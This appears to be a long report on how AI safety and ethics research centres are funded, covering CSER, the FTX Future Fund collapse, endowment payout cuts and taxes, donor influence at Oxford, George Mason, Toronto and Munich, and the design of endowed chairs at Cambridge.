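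CSER's most recent difficulties have been over the director's post. The Future of Life Institute recommended $1 million for the centre in 2023, and in *University of Cambridge* (2023) it credits its support with paying for a full five-year director's post. Matthew Connelly, a historian, became director that July, but by November 2024 he was leaving to become a vice dean at Columbia University. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered his successor an initial one-year term, to give the centre time to make the case for a permanent post. That case would depend on the success of a new master's course. CSER has not explained publicly why the five-year money did not pay for a longer appointment.

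S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. The course, an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, began that autumn. In December 2025 CSER advertised for an assistant professor to teach on it. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) described the course as popular but offered funding for only three years in the first instance. Like the Leverhulme Centre, CSER is trying to use teaching to create permanent posts, but it had not succeeded by December 2025.

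CSER was still hiring in 2026. UKRI, the British government's research funding body, funded a post on a programme for sharing research evidence with civil servants. The University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026) specifies that another post, on environmental risks, had funding from the Grantham Foundation until 30 September 2028. Neither post was about AI. A centre with a dozen funders is hard to close, but its funders may want different things, and a researcher who cares mainly about AI risk may see CSER's money move to other subjects. CHAI, with one dominant funder that shared its purpose, has stayed much closer to its original programme.

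### When the funder itself fails

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 was a bigger shock than either centre's missed applications. The fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, opened in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million that year, much of it to reduce risks from AI and pandemics. On 10 November its staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

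Grantees could lose the instalments still owed to them and might have to return money they had already received. American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to recover some payments from the two years before the failure, including those the company made while insolvent without getting fair value in return. The estate may be able to recover a gift on these grounds because the donor gets nothing of equal value for it.

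Stanford is the clearest case among universities. In a 2023 lawsuit, FTX's lawyers said Stanford had received more than $5.5 million from the FTX group. Stanford said the gifts were largely for pandemic research and that it would return all of them. Outside the universities, Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to pay FTX's estate about $26.8 million, roughly what it had received from FTX in 2022. There seems to be no full public account of what each university lost, so the loss to AI safety research is unknown.

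Suppose the fund had promised an AI safety centre $1.5 million over three years and paid the first $500,000, which the centre spent on salaries. The centre would lose the remaining $1 million, and the university might owe the estate the $500,000 already spent. The university might well take that money from the centre's other accounts. An ordinary grant that ends on schedule causes neither loss, and the director knows the end date years in advance.

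Having several funders offers less protection if they lose money together. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Open Philanthropy's own report on 2023, the funder's assets fell by 50 per cent and then recovered, while it was also dealing with the funding gaps that FTX left. A centre that relied on both FTX and Open Philanthropy would have had both funders in trouble at the same time.

### How universities cut endowment payouts

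Market losses reach endowed centres through their university's payout decisions. Brown, Dimmock, Kang and Weisbenner (2014, *American Economic Review*) studied those decisions at roughly two hundred American research universities over about two decades to 2009. They asked whether universities smooth payouts from year to year, as their published rules imply, or draw more from the endowment when other income falls, as Hansmann's idea of a reserve suggests.

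They measured each year's shock as the endowment's investment gain or loss divided by the university's total costs, which shows how much a loss matters to the university. If an endowment worth twice the annual budget loses 20 per cent of its value, the loss equals 40 per cent of the budget. The same fall in an endowment worth a tenth of the budget equals 2 per cent. They then compared each university's actual payout with the amount set by its own payout rule.

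Universities tended to pay out less than their rules prescribed after losses, but did not pay out correspondingly more after gains. The economists called this endowment hoarding, and neither smoothing nor a reserve explains it. It was strongest at universities where the endowment was close to its value when the president took office, which suggests that presidents dislike leaving behind a smaller fund than they inherited. Universities also cut staff after losses.

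The finding supports Hansmann's suspicion, drawn from Yale in the 1970s, that universities protect their endowments instead of relying on them for protection. It also makes the three-year average less reassuring. Under that rule, a 20 per cent fall in the fund cut a £400,000 payout only to about £373,000 in the first year. If the trustees paid 10 per cent less than the rule gives, the centre would get £336,000, an immediate cut of 16 per cent. A donor could write the payout rule into the gift agreement, though few universities would welcome a promise that binds them in a crisis.

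The study is a limited guide to AI safety centres because it covers whole universities. It also can't attribute all the pressure on a budget to investment losses, since a recession that hurts an endowment tends to reduce gifts and state funding too. Still, a general cut would affect a centre's own fund if that fund is in the university's pool.

Harvard's investments lost about 27 per cent in the year to June 2009. The university reduced its endowment payout by about 8 per cent for the following year and planned a further cut of about 12 per cent for the year after that. Together, the cuts come to about 19 per cent, which would be painful for a centre but would leave it with about four-fifths of its income.

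### The 2025 tax on large endowments

American universities with large endowments also pay more tax than they used to. From 2018, some private universities paid a tax of 1.4 per cent on their net investment income, which is mainly interest, dividends and the profits on investments they sell, less costs. In July 2025 Congress replaced this single rate with three, for tax years beginning after 31 December 2025. For a university whose financial year starts in July, the new rates took effect in July 2026.

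The tax applies to private universities with at least 3,000 tuition-paying students and an endowment of at least $500,000 per student. The rate depends on the endowment per student, and the university pays that rate on all its net investment income. The right-hand columns show how the tax would affect a $10 million fund that realises investment income of 6 per cent, or $600,000, and pays out $400,000 a year.

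| Endowment per student | Rate | Tax on the fund's income | As a share of the payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4 per cent | $8,400 | 2 per cent |
| Above $750,000, up to $2 million | 4 per cent | $24,000 | 6 per cent |
| Above $2 million | 8 per cent | $48,000 | 12 per cent |

A university with 10,000 students and a $25 billion endowment has $2.5 million per student, so it pays 8 per cent tax on its net investment income. If it realises $1.5 billion of that income in a year, it owes $120 million, against $21 million at the old rate. If the university spread the tax evenly across the endowment, an AI safety centre with a $10 million fund in the same pool would bear $48,000 of it. The fund would then need to earn almost half a percentage point more each year to keep its real value. The university might instead pay the tax from its general budget, or delay selling investments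 that have gained in value.

Berkeley does not pay the tax because it is a public university, and the tax does not apply to Oxford or Cambridge. Princeton and Yale pay the top rate. A gift to endow a centre would therefore fund slightly more research at Berkeley than at Yale, if the two invested equally well.

### How the shocks compare

Set side by side, the losses differ greatly in size:

| Event | Effect on yearly income |
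|---|---|
| Harvard's payout cuts after 2009 | Down 19 per cent over two years |
| Tax at 8 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent, charged to the fund | Down 10 per cent of the payout |
| CSER's second Templeton grant | Down 41 per cent on the first, after a gap of fourteen months |
| CHAI's main funder leaving, on awards to June 2022 | Down 85 to 95 per cent |

No one has reported that CHAI has suffered the last of these. But a centre on five-year grants must win four renewals to last 25 years. If each renewal has an 80 per cent chance, the centre has a 41 per cent chance of winning all four. At 90 per cent, it has a 66 per cent chance. If a centre has five funders that give equal amounts, losing one cuts its budget by a fifth, about as much as Harvard's payout cuts did.

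An endowment provides steadier income than a grant of the same size, but much less of it each year. Had Berkeley endowed the $12 million renewal of 2021 at a payout rate of 4 per cent, CHAI would have received about $480,000 a year, a fifth of what the grant provided each year. An endowment of that size could not have paid for the 25 doctoral students, but it makes sense for protecting a director, an administrator and two or three researchers, with grants paying for everyone else.

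This record probably makes renewable grants look safer than they are. CHAI and CSER are easy to study because they survived, publish reports and advertise jobs. A centre that lost its only grant after three years may have left only a dead website, and a proposal that never found a first grant may have left no trace. CSER itself nearly failed to find its first grant in 2013. The failures of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute are known partly because both institutes were famous.

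A fair test would start with every university centre for AI safety, AI ethics or existential risk announced between 2010 and 2020, including those that closed or never opened. For each centre, it would need yearly income by funder, the end date of every grant, and the number of researchers still employed three years after the largest grant ended. Few of those centres have endowments, so the comparison group would have to be small endowed research centres in other subjects at the same universities, with their payouts through 2009 and 2022. University finance offices hold nearly all of these figures, and funders could require universities to publish them as a condition of a grant.

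## Donor influence: the Schwarzman gift and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI

In June 2019 Oxford announced a gift of £150 million from Stephen Schwarzman, the co-founder and chief executive of the American investment firm Blackstone, along with plans for an Institute for Ethics in AI. The gift drew protests over Schwarzman's business and politics, but nobody seems to have shown that he influenced the institute's research. Disputes at George Mason University in Virginia and at the University of Toronto show more clearly how a donor can affect academic decisions.

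### What Schwarzman paid for

The gift was mainly for a building, the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities. The centre houses the Institute for Ethics in AI and seven faculties, from English to theology, along with a library, a 500-seat concert hall and a 250-seat theatre. The University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* called the gift the largest since the Renaissance and said the university would seek further donations for the building and its programmes.

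Some of those donations came from Schwarzman himself. In March 2022, when the city council approved the plans, he gave another £25 million towards the building, according to the University of Oxford's *£25 million uplift for Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities*. Later gifts brought his total to £185 million, according to the university's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford* (2025). The centre opened to academics on 13 October 2025 and began its public programme in April 2026.

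Oxford does not seem to have published how much of the £185 million went to the building, to humanities programmes and to the institute. Some early reports implied that the institute would get the whole donation. Hellard, in *Oxford University accepts £150m for AI ethics research*, wrote that Oxford had received the donation to build an AI ethics institute, and Alliance magazine described the whole sum as a gift for the institute.

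The institute is much too small to account for the full £185 million. Birkbeck's *Oxford Launches Institute for Ethics in AI with Team of Philosophers* lists a first team of three professors, two postdoctoral fellows and two graduate students. By March 2022 the institute had eight academics and four doctoral students. In the summer of 2026, its *Institute team* listed sixteen academic staff, eight graduate scholars and nine administrators. Several of the sixteen academics also hold posts elsewhere in Oxford. If each cost £100,000 a year with overheads, the total would be £1.6 million. At a payout rate of 4 per cent, an endowment of £40 million could pay for all sixteen, and the full £185 million would have paid for 74.

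A donor other than Schwarzman endowed at least one of the institute's posts. Brendan McCord, an AI entrepreneur who founded the non-profit Cosmos Institute, says in the University of Oxford's announcement of its Human-Centered AI Lab that his side endowed the university's first professorship of philosophy and AI. Philipp Koralus holds this McCord chair and directs the lab, which the Cosmos Institute also funds, according to Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024). Oxford does not seem to have said whether Schwarzman's money endows any of the other posts.

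Smaller sums come from other funders. One doctoral student holds a scholarship from Baillie Gifford, an investment firm, and one associate professor is a fellow of AI2050, a programme of the charity that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife. Assessing whether donors influence the institute would mean examining all of these funders, and Schwarzman may not be the most important of them.

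The philosopher John Tasioulas was the institute's first director. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director* announced that Harcourt, another Oxford philosopher, would take over for twelve months. DLD's *Edward Harcourt*, a speaker profile for a January 2026 conference, still called him interim director. By summer 2026, the institute's staff list and the University of Oxford's *Professor Edward Harcourt* had dropped the word "interim", though Oxford does not seem to have announced a permanent appointment.

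### The objections

In September 2019 a group of academics, students, local councillors and campaigners published an open letter against the gift. It had 42 signatories when the student newspaper Cherwell first reported on it, and later 94, including 23 faculty members, according to Yale Daily News. The letter objected mainly to how Schwarzman had made his fortune. Blackstone buys companies and property, often with borrowed money, and aims to sell them at a profit. The letter said the centre would be built on "the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people".

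*Too Close for Comfort* (Jacob, 2019) gives the fullest account of the objections. Jacob's campaign group had signed the letter. In 2019 Leilani Farha, a United Nations housing expert, had accused Blackstone of harming tenants by treating homes as financial assets. Reporters at The Intercept had linked two companies in which Blackstone had a stake to deforestation in the Amazon. Blackstone rejected both accusations, saying Farha had made significant factual errors and that The Intercept was "blatantly wrong". Schwarzman had also advised President Trump.

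Other critics disliked the naming of the building. René Christian Moya, who ran an American housing campaign, told Jacob that Schwarzman was buying some of Oxford's prestige to repair his reputation. Jacob reports that Schwarzman once withdrew a $125 million gift to Yale because the university would not name a building after a living donor. If so, he valued naming rights highly, and a university that can offer them has some bargaining power. It could ask in return for unrestricted money, or for an endowment that pays for staff as well as a building.

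The critics also complained of secrecy. Oxford negotiated with Schwarzman for about three years and announced the gift three days before the end of the academic year, when most faculty members first learned of it. A non-disclosure agreement covered the negotiations, and the university refused to publish its ethical review. Jacob quotes the university's explanation that publication would put it at a disadvantage against other universities competing for the same donors.

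Schwarzman's interest in AI received less attention, but it matters more for an AI safety centre. He told the BBC that most governments were unprepared for AI and would have to rely on universities to think it through. The year before, he had promised $350 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a college of computing. Oxford had been discussing a humanities building for more than a decade, but it created the AI institute as part of the 2019 announcement. The institute is therefore the part of the project most likely to reflect Schwarzman's interests, although Oxford's philosophers had their own good reasons to want one.

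His financial interest in AI has grown since then. Blackstone bought the data centre company QTS in 2021 for about $10 billion, and in 2024 it led the purchase of AirTrunk, an Australian data centre operator, for about A$24 billion. Data centre owners gain when AI developers need more capacity and lose if governments limit how much computing developers may use. Reviewers of the gift in 2019 could not have considered these purchases. A donor with little stake in a centre's conclusions at the time of the gift may acquire a large one later, while the building still bears his name.

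*New Oxford academic centre symbolises UKs big donor era*, a June 2026 agency report in The Standard, quotes the centre's cultural director as saying that Schwarzman had been "engaged" during the years of construction. His portrait hangs near the atrium. His involvement in the building shows that the relationship continued long after he signed the agreement, but it is not evidence that he is interested in what the philosophers there publish.

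### Oxford's answers

The university told Cherwell that its donations committee had approved Schwarzman after considering ethical, legal, financial and reputational issues, and that gifts to the university should not influence academic freedom or content. Louise Richardson, then vice-chancellor, asked on BBC radio whether people really thought Oxford should refuse its biggest gift in modern times. Her question about the benefits was fair, but it did not address the critics' complaint that they could not see how the committee had weighed those benefits.

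According to Cherwell's *Lack of transparency* (2025), the committee's ten members review gifts above £1 million and smaller ones that carry a higher risk. They declined 12 per cent of the proposed donations they considered in 2021–22. About 700 organisations are exempt from review for sums up to £5 million, and Oxford will not name the companies among them. An AI company could therefore be exempt without the public knowing.

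Christ Church, Oxford's *Ethical Gift Giving Policy* reproduces the committee's guidelines, which the college adopted in May 2020. Committee members must consider whether a gift might limit freedom of enquiry or create a conflict of interest for the university or for the people who benefit from it. They may consider a donor with a "tarnished" reputation if the behaviour that damaged it has clearly stopped. Once they have approved a gift from a donor, they assume that later gifts are acceptable unless circumstances have changed. They may reconsider an old gift only if new information emerges that the university could not reasonably have known at the time. Blackstone's later purchases of data centres would be hard to fit under that rule because they happened after the gift.

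According to the University of Oxford's *Donations and research funding*, the university generally will not take money from tobacco companies, and it accepts fossil fuel money only for certain uses and from funders with credible plans to reach net zero emissions. The document lists no similar rule for AI companies. The Abdallas, who compared technology companies with tobacco companies, would presumably want one. A complete ban would be hard to justify because some safety research needs access to a company's systems, but Oxford could require separate approval when a company pays for research on how governments should regulate it.

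In a donor charter updated in July 2024, the University of Oxford (2024) promises to keep donors informed about recruitment to posts they have funded, but reserves the right to nominate candidates and run the search itself. If the university's priorities change, it will discuss other uses for a restricted gift with the donor. This consultation is courteous and often legally necessary, but it also gives the donor a second chance to influence the subject years after the gift.

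These rules cover donors' requests but are less useful against what academics do unprompted, such as avoiding a sensitive subject. The institute's researchers work on privacy, criminal justice and the law of AI, and could presumably publish a paper on the ethics of data centres or corporate landlords. If they did not, an outsider could not tell whether they had felt discouraged or had been busy with other work.

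### Where a donor gains influence

A donor can affect a centre at several points, and only some of them disappear when the university has received all the money.

| Source of influence | What the donor can do | After the last payment |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of subject | Pay for one question and not another | The restriction stays |
| Seat on a committee | Help to choose or assess staff | Lasts as long as the agreement allows |
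| Payment by instalments | Stop paying | Ends |
| Naming | Make the gift depend on a name | The name stays, but the donor has no payment to withhold |
| Hope of another gift | Give more, or give elsewhere | Lasts while the donor might give again |

Choosing a subject is the most common form of donor influence and probably has the largest effect. Nearly every gift to an AI safety centre works this way, and people who worry about AI risk usually approve when a donor pays for research on it. But the wording of a gift can affect who applies. If a donor offers money for "AI that promotes human flourishing", applicants who think companies should stop building such systems may decide that the job is not for them, even if the donor tells no one what to conclude.

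George Mason University gave a donor a more direct role. In April 2018, after a student group sued for access, the university released old agreements with the Charles Koch Foundation, a charity that the industrialist Charles Koch uses to support free-market ideas. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Not Just Koch Money*, deals from 2007 and 2009 let the foundation choose two of the five members of a committee that assessed candidates for a professorship. The foundation also had influence through advisory boards that assessed the professors' performance.

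The foundation had two of the committee's five votes. If the committee decided by majority, the foundation's members needed only one ally to get their way. They could also argue for or against candidates when the committee drew up its shortlist, before any vote.

The university and the foundation disagreed about how much influence the foundation had. CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university* reported that it had a say in hiring and firing professors. Hardin (2018), in *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants*, said on the foundation's behalf that this was inaccurate. The foundation also said that it could only recommend candidates, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Why the Koch brothers find higher education worth their money*. Nonprofit Quarterly quotes a statement by George Mason's president, Ángel Cabrera, that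 all but the earliest agreements left the final decision to the university. He admitted, however, that they fell short of the academic independence he expected.

Cabrera ordered a review. A committee read hundreds of gift agreements and found nearly 30 with potentially problematic terms, and the university tightened its rules in 2019, CBS News reported. UnKoch My Campus, a group that campaigns against the foundation's influence, complained in *A Closer Look at GMU’s Review of Gift Agreements* (2018) that the committee had played down its findings by suggesting it had found nothing "egregious". It also objected that the committee had left out research centres such as Mercatus, a free-market institute at the university. That omission would matter for AI, because a centre is more likely than a whole department to depend on one donor.

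None of this shows that the foundation changed an appointment. The professors may have been the best candidates, and the foundation probably chose the economics department because it already had a reputation for free-market views. The case does show that administrators can deny for years, in good faith or otherwise, that donors have any such role while the signed agreements provide for one. *George Mason University’s Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency*, an AAUP article by a George Mason academic, adds that the university's fundraising foundation paid an estimated 75 per cent of the president's salary.

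In March 2018, weeks before the release of the old agreements, George Mason University (2018) announced another $5 million from the Charles Koch Foundation to hire three economists. The foundation's *George Mason University Foundation Gift Agreement* (2018) ran for seven years and could be ended early. Spread evenly, the money came to about $240,000 a year for each economist. Tenured professors can stay for decades, so without an extension the university would have had to find other money to pay those salaries from March 2025. A department in that position has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the donor.

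The dispute at the University of Toronto arose from a donor's conversation with a university fundraiser, not from a gift agreement. In August 2020 a selection committee at the law faculty chose Valentina Azarova, a specialist in international law, to direct its human rights programme. Early in September David Spiro, a tax court judge and a donor to the university, told the fundraiser he was concerned about the appointment. Azarova had published work critical of Israel's conduct in the occupied Palestinian territories. The dean, Edward Iacobucci, learned of Spiro's concern and ended the recruitment within days.

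The dean said that he had never made a formal offer and that Azarova could not get permission to work in Canada by the date the faculty needed her. The university asked Thomas Cromwell, a retired judge of the Supreme Court of Canada, to review the decision. In March 2021 he reported that he would not infer that outside influence had played any part in it. But the Canadian Association of University Teachers called the decision politically motivated and in April censured the university, asking academics to refuse jobs and speaking invitations there. Toronto later offered Azarova the post, which she turned down, and extended its protection of academic freedom to jobs of this kind. The association lifted the censure that November.

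Both sides accepted that the donor had raised the matter and that the dean had heard about it. They disagreed about why the dean acted, and the timing fits either explanation. Publishing every gift agreement at Toronto would not have helped, since Spiro's influence, if he had any, did not depend on a contract. A rule that fundraisers may not pass donors' opinions of a candidate to the person making the appointment would have prevented the dispute. Such a rule would be particularly useful for AI safety centres, whose directors often both raise money and choose staff.

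### Money from technology companies

In January 2019, five months before the Schwarzman announcement, Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years to help start an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. The company was under investigation in several countries over its handling of personal data. Facebook and the university said the institute would be independent, and the university appointed Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics already on its staff, to run it.

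The contract gave Facebook more power than that suggested. According to German newspaper reports from late 2019, it named Lütge as director and divided the money into yearly instalments that Facebook could stop paying. Facebook may never have considered stopping, but each instalment was worth about $1.5 million, and a new institute that lost one would have had to dismiss people quickly. The institute's researchers were also studying questions in which Facebook had a direct commercial interest, whereas Schwarzman had no such interest in most of the work at Oxford in 2019.

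A company can also learn an ethicist's views before funding him. Lütge had argued before Facebook's gift that markets and ethics are compatible, a respectable position that did not depend on the company's money. Companies may more often raise the profile of scholars whose views they already like than change a scholar's mind with a grant, though the second is the usual worry about bias. The Abdallas were also concerned about this kind of selection.

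Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, has made a much larger pledge in Britain. On 15 October 2026 it promised $250 million for AI safety research, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper. The pledge provides computing power worth $50 million a year for five years, which recipients will use through Nvidia's British cloud partners. The recipients include Imperial and a laboratory it founded with Oxford and University College London. Imperial had not said which projects or departments would benefit.

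Nvidia's pledge is nominally worth about as much as Schwarzman's gift of £185 million (roughly $250 million), and none of it goes on concert halls. But the pledge is for computing time, which researchers cannot use to pay salaries or save for later. Its value also depends on who calculates it, because time that a cloud company would sell for $50 million costs less than that to supply, and some of it might otherwise have gone unsold.

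The form of the gift also favours certain questions. Academic researchers badly need computing power to study large AI systems, for example to test whether a safeguard still works after a system is retrained. Very few of them can afford it, so the pledge may enable a good deal of useful safety research. It offers almost nothing to a lawyer studying liability, or to an economist asking whether governments should restrict the sale of advanced chips. Nvidia has not forbidden that work, but its pledge makes technical safety research much easier to fund.

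Five years of free computing also gives a laboratory time to build its methods around one supplier's hardware. When the pledge ends in 2031, the laboratory will need to buy computing, find another donor, or ask Nvidia to continue. Asking Nvidia would be easiest, and a laboratory that expected to do so might be careful in 2030 about what it published on the chip industry. Universities could reduce this risk by letting an independent panel allocate the computing time, and by asking now for a commitment that does not depend on what the researchers find. Neither Nvidia nor the universities seem to have published the terms of the pledge.

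### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have studied the effect of company money far more thoroughly than anyone has in AI. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. They included 75 papers that compared drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding.

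Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), so if 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 67 of 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers had only four papers on harmful side effects and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

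Sponsored studies were no worse than independent ones on most of the usual measures of quality, such as random assignment of patients to treatments. They did slightly better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate for independent studies (0.70 to 0.98). Lundh and his colleagues thought this difference came from things the usual measures do not cover. For instance, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, or leave disappointing trials unpublished.

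This is the best measured evidence on the question, but it compares studies that companies chose to sponsor with studies they did not. Companies may fund drugs that are more likely to work, which would produce part of the gap without any bias. Nobody can assign sponsors at random to measure that part.

The figures may not apply to AI in the same way. A drug company usually sponsors a trial of its own product and often helps to design it, whereas Schwarzman gave money for a building that houses an institute. Reviewers can also count a trial's result as favourable or not, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a paper on the moral status of chatbots favours Nvidia. The closest parallel in AI is a university team that a developer pays to test whether its own model is safe. Much like researchers in a sponsored drug trial, that team could test for dangers the model is known to avoid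 or leave a bad result out of the published report.

The effect of funding might be larger in AI ethics than in medicine. Drug companies have to register many of their trials in advance, and regulators examine the data before a drug goes on sale. AI ethics has no comparable checks, and its arguments depend more on judgement. But the effect could also be smaller, since philosophers can make a name for themselves by attacking powerful companies, and tenured professors risk little by doing so. The medical figures are a good reason to expect some effect when a sponsor's product is being tested, but they can't be used to estimate the effect of a general gift to an ethics institute.

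### A gift already paid and a grant due for renewal

If Facebook had endowed the Munich institute with its $7.5 million, a 4 per cent payout would have provided about $300,000 a year, a fifth of the yearly instalment, and Facebook could not have stopped the payments. The institute would have been smaller, but its staff could have criticised social media companies at less risk to its funding. Facebook could also have paid the full $7.5 million at the start for the university to spend over five years, which would have removed the instalments without shrinking the budget. Paying upfront is probably the better choice for a donor who has a limited sum to give and wants to protect a centre's independence.

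Under either arrangement, the university can still hope for further gifts. Schwarzman gave £35 million after his first gift, almost a quarter as much again, and Oxford was seeking money for the building throughout those years. Administrators therefore had good reason to keep him happy, whatever the 2019 agreement obliged him to pay. The institute's philosophers had less reason, because the later money whose purpose is known went to construction and they could expect little of it. The prospect of a second gift thus puts pressure mainly on the people who would spend it or have to ask for it. Researchers are often among those people at a centre with twenty staff, though they may not be at a large university.

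An endowment can also lock in a donor's influence. If the Koch foundation had endowed a professorship and permanently kept two seats on the selection committee, it would have had a vote each time the chair fell vacant, long after its last payment. A grant with the same terms would have expired, and the university could have refused to renew it. George Mason's old agreements had expired by the time the public read them. Paying in full reduces a donor's influence only if the agreement gives the donor no continuing role.

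Researchers could test how much the approaching end of a grant affects what a centre's staff publish. For each privately funded centre, they would record when each grant came up for renewal and collect what staff published in the years around that date, including blog posts and evidence to governments, which appear faster than journal articles. Readers unaware of the funding would then judge how far each piece went against the funder's interests. If staff became milder as renewal approached and franker once the money was secure, while staff at endowed centres showed no such pattern, that would be strong evidence that renewal gives donors influence over what staff publish. There are too few endowed AI safety centres for this comparison, so the study would also need to include centres on energy, food or medicine.

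Such a study would miss people a centre never hired. To study those cases, universities would have to record each shortlist and any contact with donors during the search, and let an outside reviewer see the records. Toronto's case became public only because faculty members objected loudly. Most rejected candidates never learn why they were turned down, and many would not want the publicity even if they knew.

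At Oxford's institute, McCord endowed Koralus's chair, and McCord's organisation funds the lab that Koralus directs. Oxford does not seem to have said how long the lab's funding will last. If the two men fell out over the direction of AI, Koralus could keep the professorship and go on writing what he liked, but he might lose the lab.

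## Whether endowed chairs stay with AI safety

An endowed chair secures one professor's salary, as McCord's gift to Oxford does for Koralus, but it does much less to secure funding for the subject. Professors retire or take other jobs, and their successors need only fit the wording of the gift and the preferences of the people making the appointment. A donor who endows a chair in "artificial intelligence" because a safety researcher will hold it could be paying for someone who designs faster chips thirty years later.

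### How a university sets up a chair

Cambridge publishes the rules for its chairs in its official journal, the Reporter, so outsiders can follow the process. Once a donor has agreed to give, the faculty or department makes the case for the post and a committee checks the funding. The university's Council then puts a proposal, called a Grace, to the Regent House, the body of academics and senior staff that governs Cambridge. A Grace passes automatically unless members ask for a vote or the Council withdraws it. Members had eight days to ask for a vote on the April batch in Cambridge University Reporter's *Graces* (2025).

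That batch included a Professorship of Integrated Cancer Medicine, which the Kidani Memorial Trust paid for. Under its rules, the professorship's fund exists to advance research in that field by supporting the chair. Three Managers control the money: the heads of the medical school and the oncology department, and one person the school's council appoints. They can spend the income on the professor's salary, national insurance, pension and indirect costs. The donor has no seat among the Managers, and a separate Board of Electors chooses the professor.

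Cambridge set up the Kidani chair for a "single tenure", meaning that the post ends when its first holder leaves, and will make it permanent once the whole gift has arrived. This protects the university if the donor stops paying. In July 2026 Cambridge also proposed a single tenure for its EDSAC Professorship of Computer Science, although endowment income will cover the full salary, according to Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices by the General Board* (2026). If Cambridge never extended that post, the endowment would outlast it. A donor to AI safety should therefore check that the gift agreement makes both the post and the fund permanent.

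The electors have a good deal of freedom. The EDSAC chair is open to anyone with experience "in the general field" of its title, which is computer science. One argument for creating it was that the department already attracted money from research councils and industry, and that the new professor should attract more. The electors could still choose a safety researcher, but one who argues for limits on what companies may build is unlikely to bring in much industrial funding. Advertisements can also add requirements. In *Professorship of Public Policy* (2025), the University of Cambridge asked for a successful leader to join the senior team of a new school, as well as for work in the field.

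Cambridge can also change a chair's title to suit its holder. In April 2025 it proposed renaming the Professorship of Linguistics the Professorship of Theoretical Linguistics, at the holder's request. The Professorship of Veterinary Science became Comparative Pathology in 2007, and Cambridge proposed changing it back from October 2026, when the holder retires, to attract the widest pool of candidates. For a new Rokos Professorship of Government, Cambridge plans to settle the exact title only after electing someone, so that it reflects that person's specialism (Cambridge University Reporter, 2026).

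Renaming a chair does not change the purpose of its endowment. But if that purpose is as broad as research in artificial intelligence, the university can move the chair away from safety without changing the purpose.

### When the holder leaves

A chair's endowment keeps earning income while the post is vacant, and Cambridge's funds differ in how their Managers may use it. The Kidani fund supports integrated cancer medicine, but during a vacancy its income can go to research in cancer medicine more widely. The fund for a chair in Irish history is stricter, since its spare income must be used for Irish history. The rules for a chair in cognitive neurology are stricter still. Under Cambridge University Reporter's *Graces* (2025) for November, the Managers may only spend that fund's spare income on the professor's work or save it for later years.

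If a chair in AI safety had rules like the Kidani fund's, its endowment could pay for general AI research whenever the chair was vacant. Chairs can stay vacant for some time. In July 2026 Cambridge reported that the electors to its Frank Ramsey Professorship of Economics had been unable to choose anyone, and it suspended the chair until the end of August. Finding a professor of AI safety could be harder than finding one in a broad field like economics, because the subject is young and AI companies can offer its leading researchers far more money than a university can.

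Donors can write much narrower purposes. Eirion Neubauer's gift for doctoral students at Cambridge covers every area of the mathematical sciences "excluding string theory". Beryl Saich's bequest pays for students working on climate change solutions unrelated to fossil fuels. The Managers of the Saich fund have also agreed to give the awards to students at the university's Centre for Climate Repair, or a successor, for as long as one exists. An AI safety centre would benefit from a promise of that kind. But this one is an agreement by the Managers, recorded in a footnote to the rules, so later Managers could presumably drop it more easily than change the fund's purpose.

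An exclusion clause would be harder to write for AI safety than for string theory. A donor might want to exclude research that makes AI systems more powerful, but a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably can both reduce accidents and make the product easier to sell. The Managers would have to judge such cases one at a time, probably with advice from the professor whose work was in question.

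### What a chair costs

The size of the endowment determines whether a gift creates a new post or adds a little money to an existing one. The table applies a 4 per cent payout rate to a range of chairs.

| Chair | Endowment | Yearly payout |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI, Michigan State (2018) | $1 million | $40,000 |
| Chair in honour of Stephen Hawking, Cambridge (2012) | $2 million | $80,000 |
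| Average of 72 posts, Carnegie Mellon | $2.97 million | $119,000 |
| Global health, Cambridge (2024) | £4.2 million | £168,000 |
| Computer science, Georgetown (2025) | $13.7 million | $548,000 |

The global health chair is the best guide to the cost of endowing a post in full. According to Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices by the General Board* (2024), a gift of about £4.2 million from the Hong Kong Jockey Club was enough to fund it permanently. The Hawking chair has a much smaller endowment. Dennis Avery's donation included $2 million towards the professor's salary, and Physics World reported that the deeds also set a minimum salary, so other funds must cover the rest.

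Carnegie Mellon University's *Make Possible Campaign* counts $214 million raised for 72 endowed professorships, deanships and headships. An average payout of $119,000 would probably not cover a senior computer scientist's salary and benefits, so most of those posts must also draw on the university's own budget.

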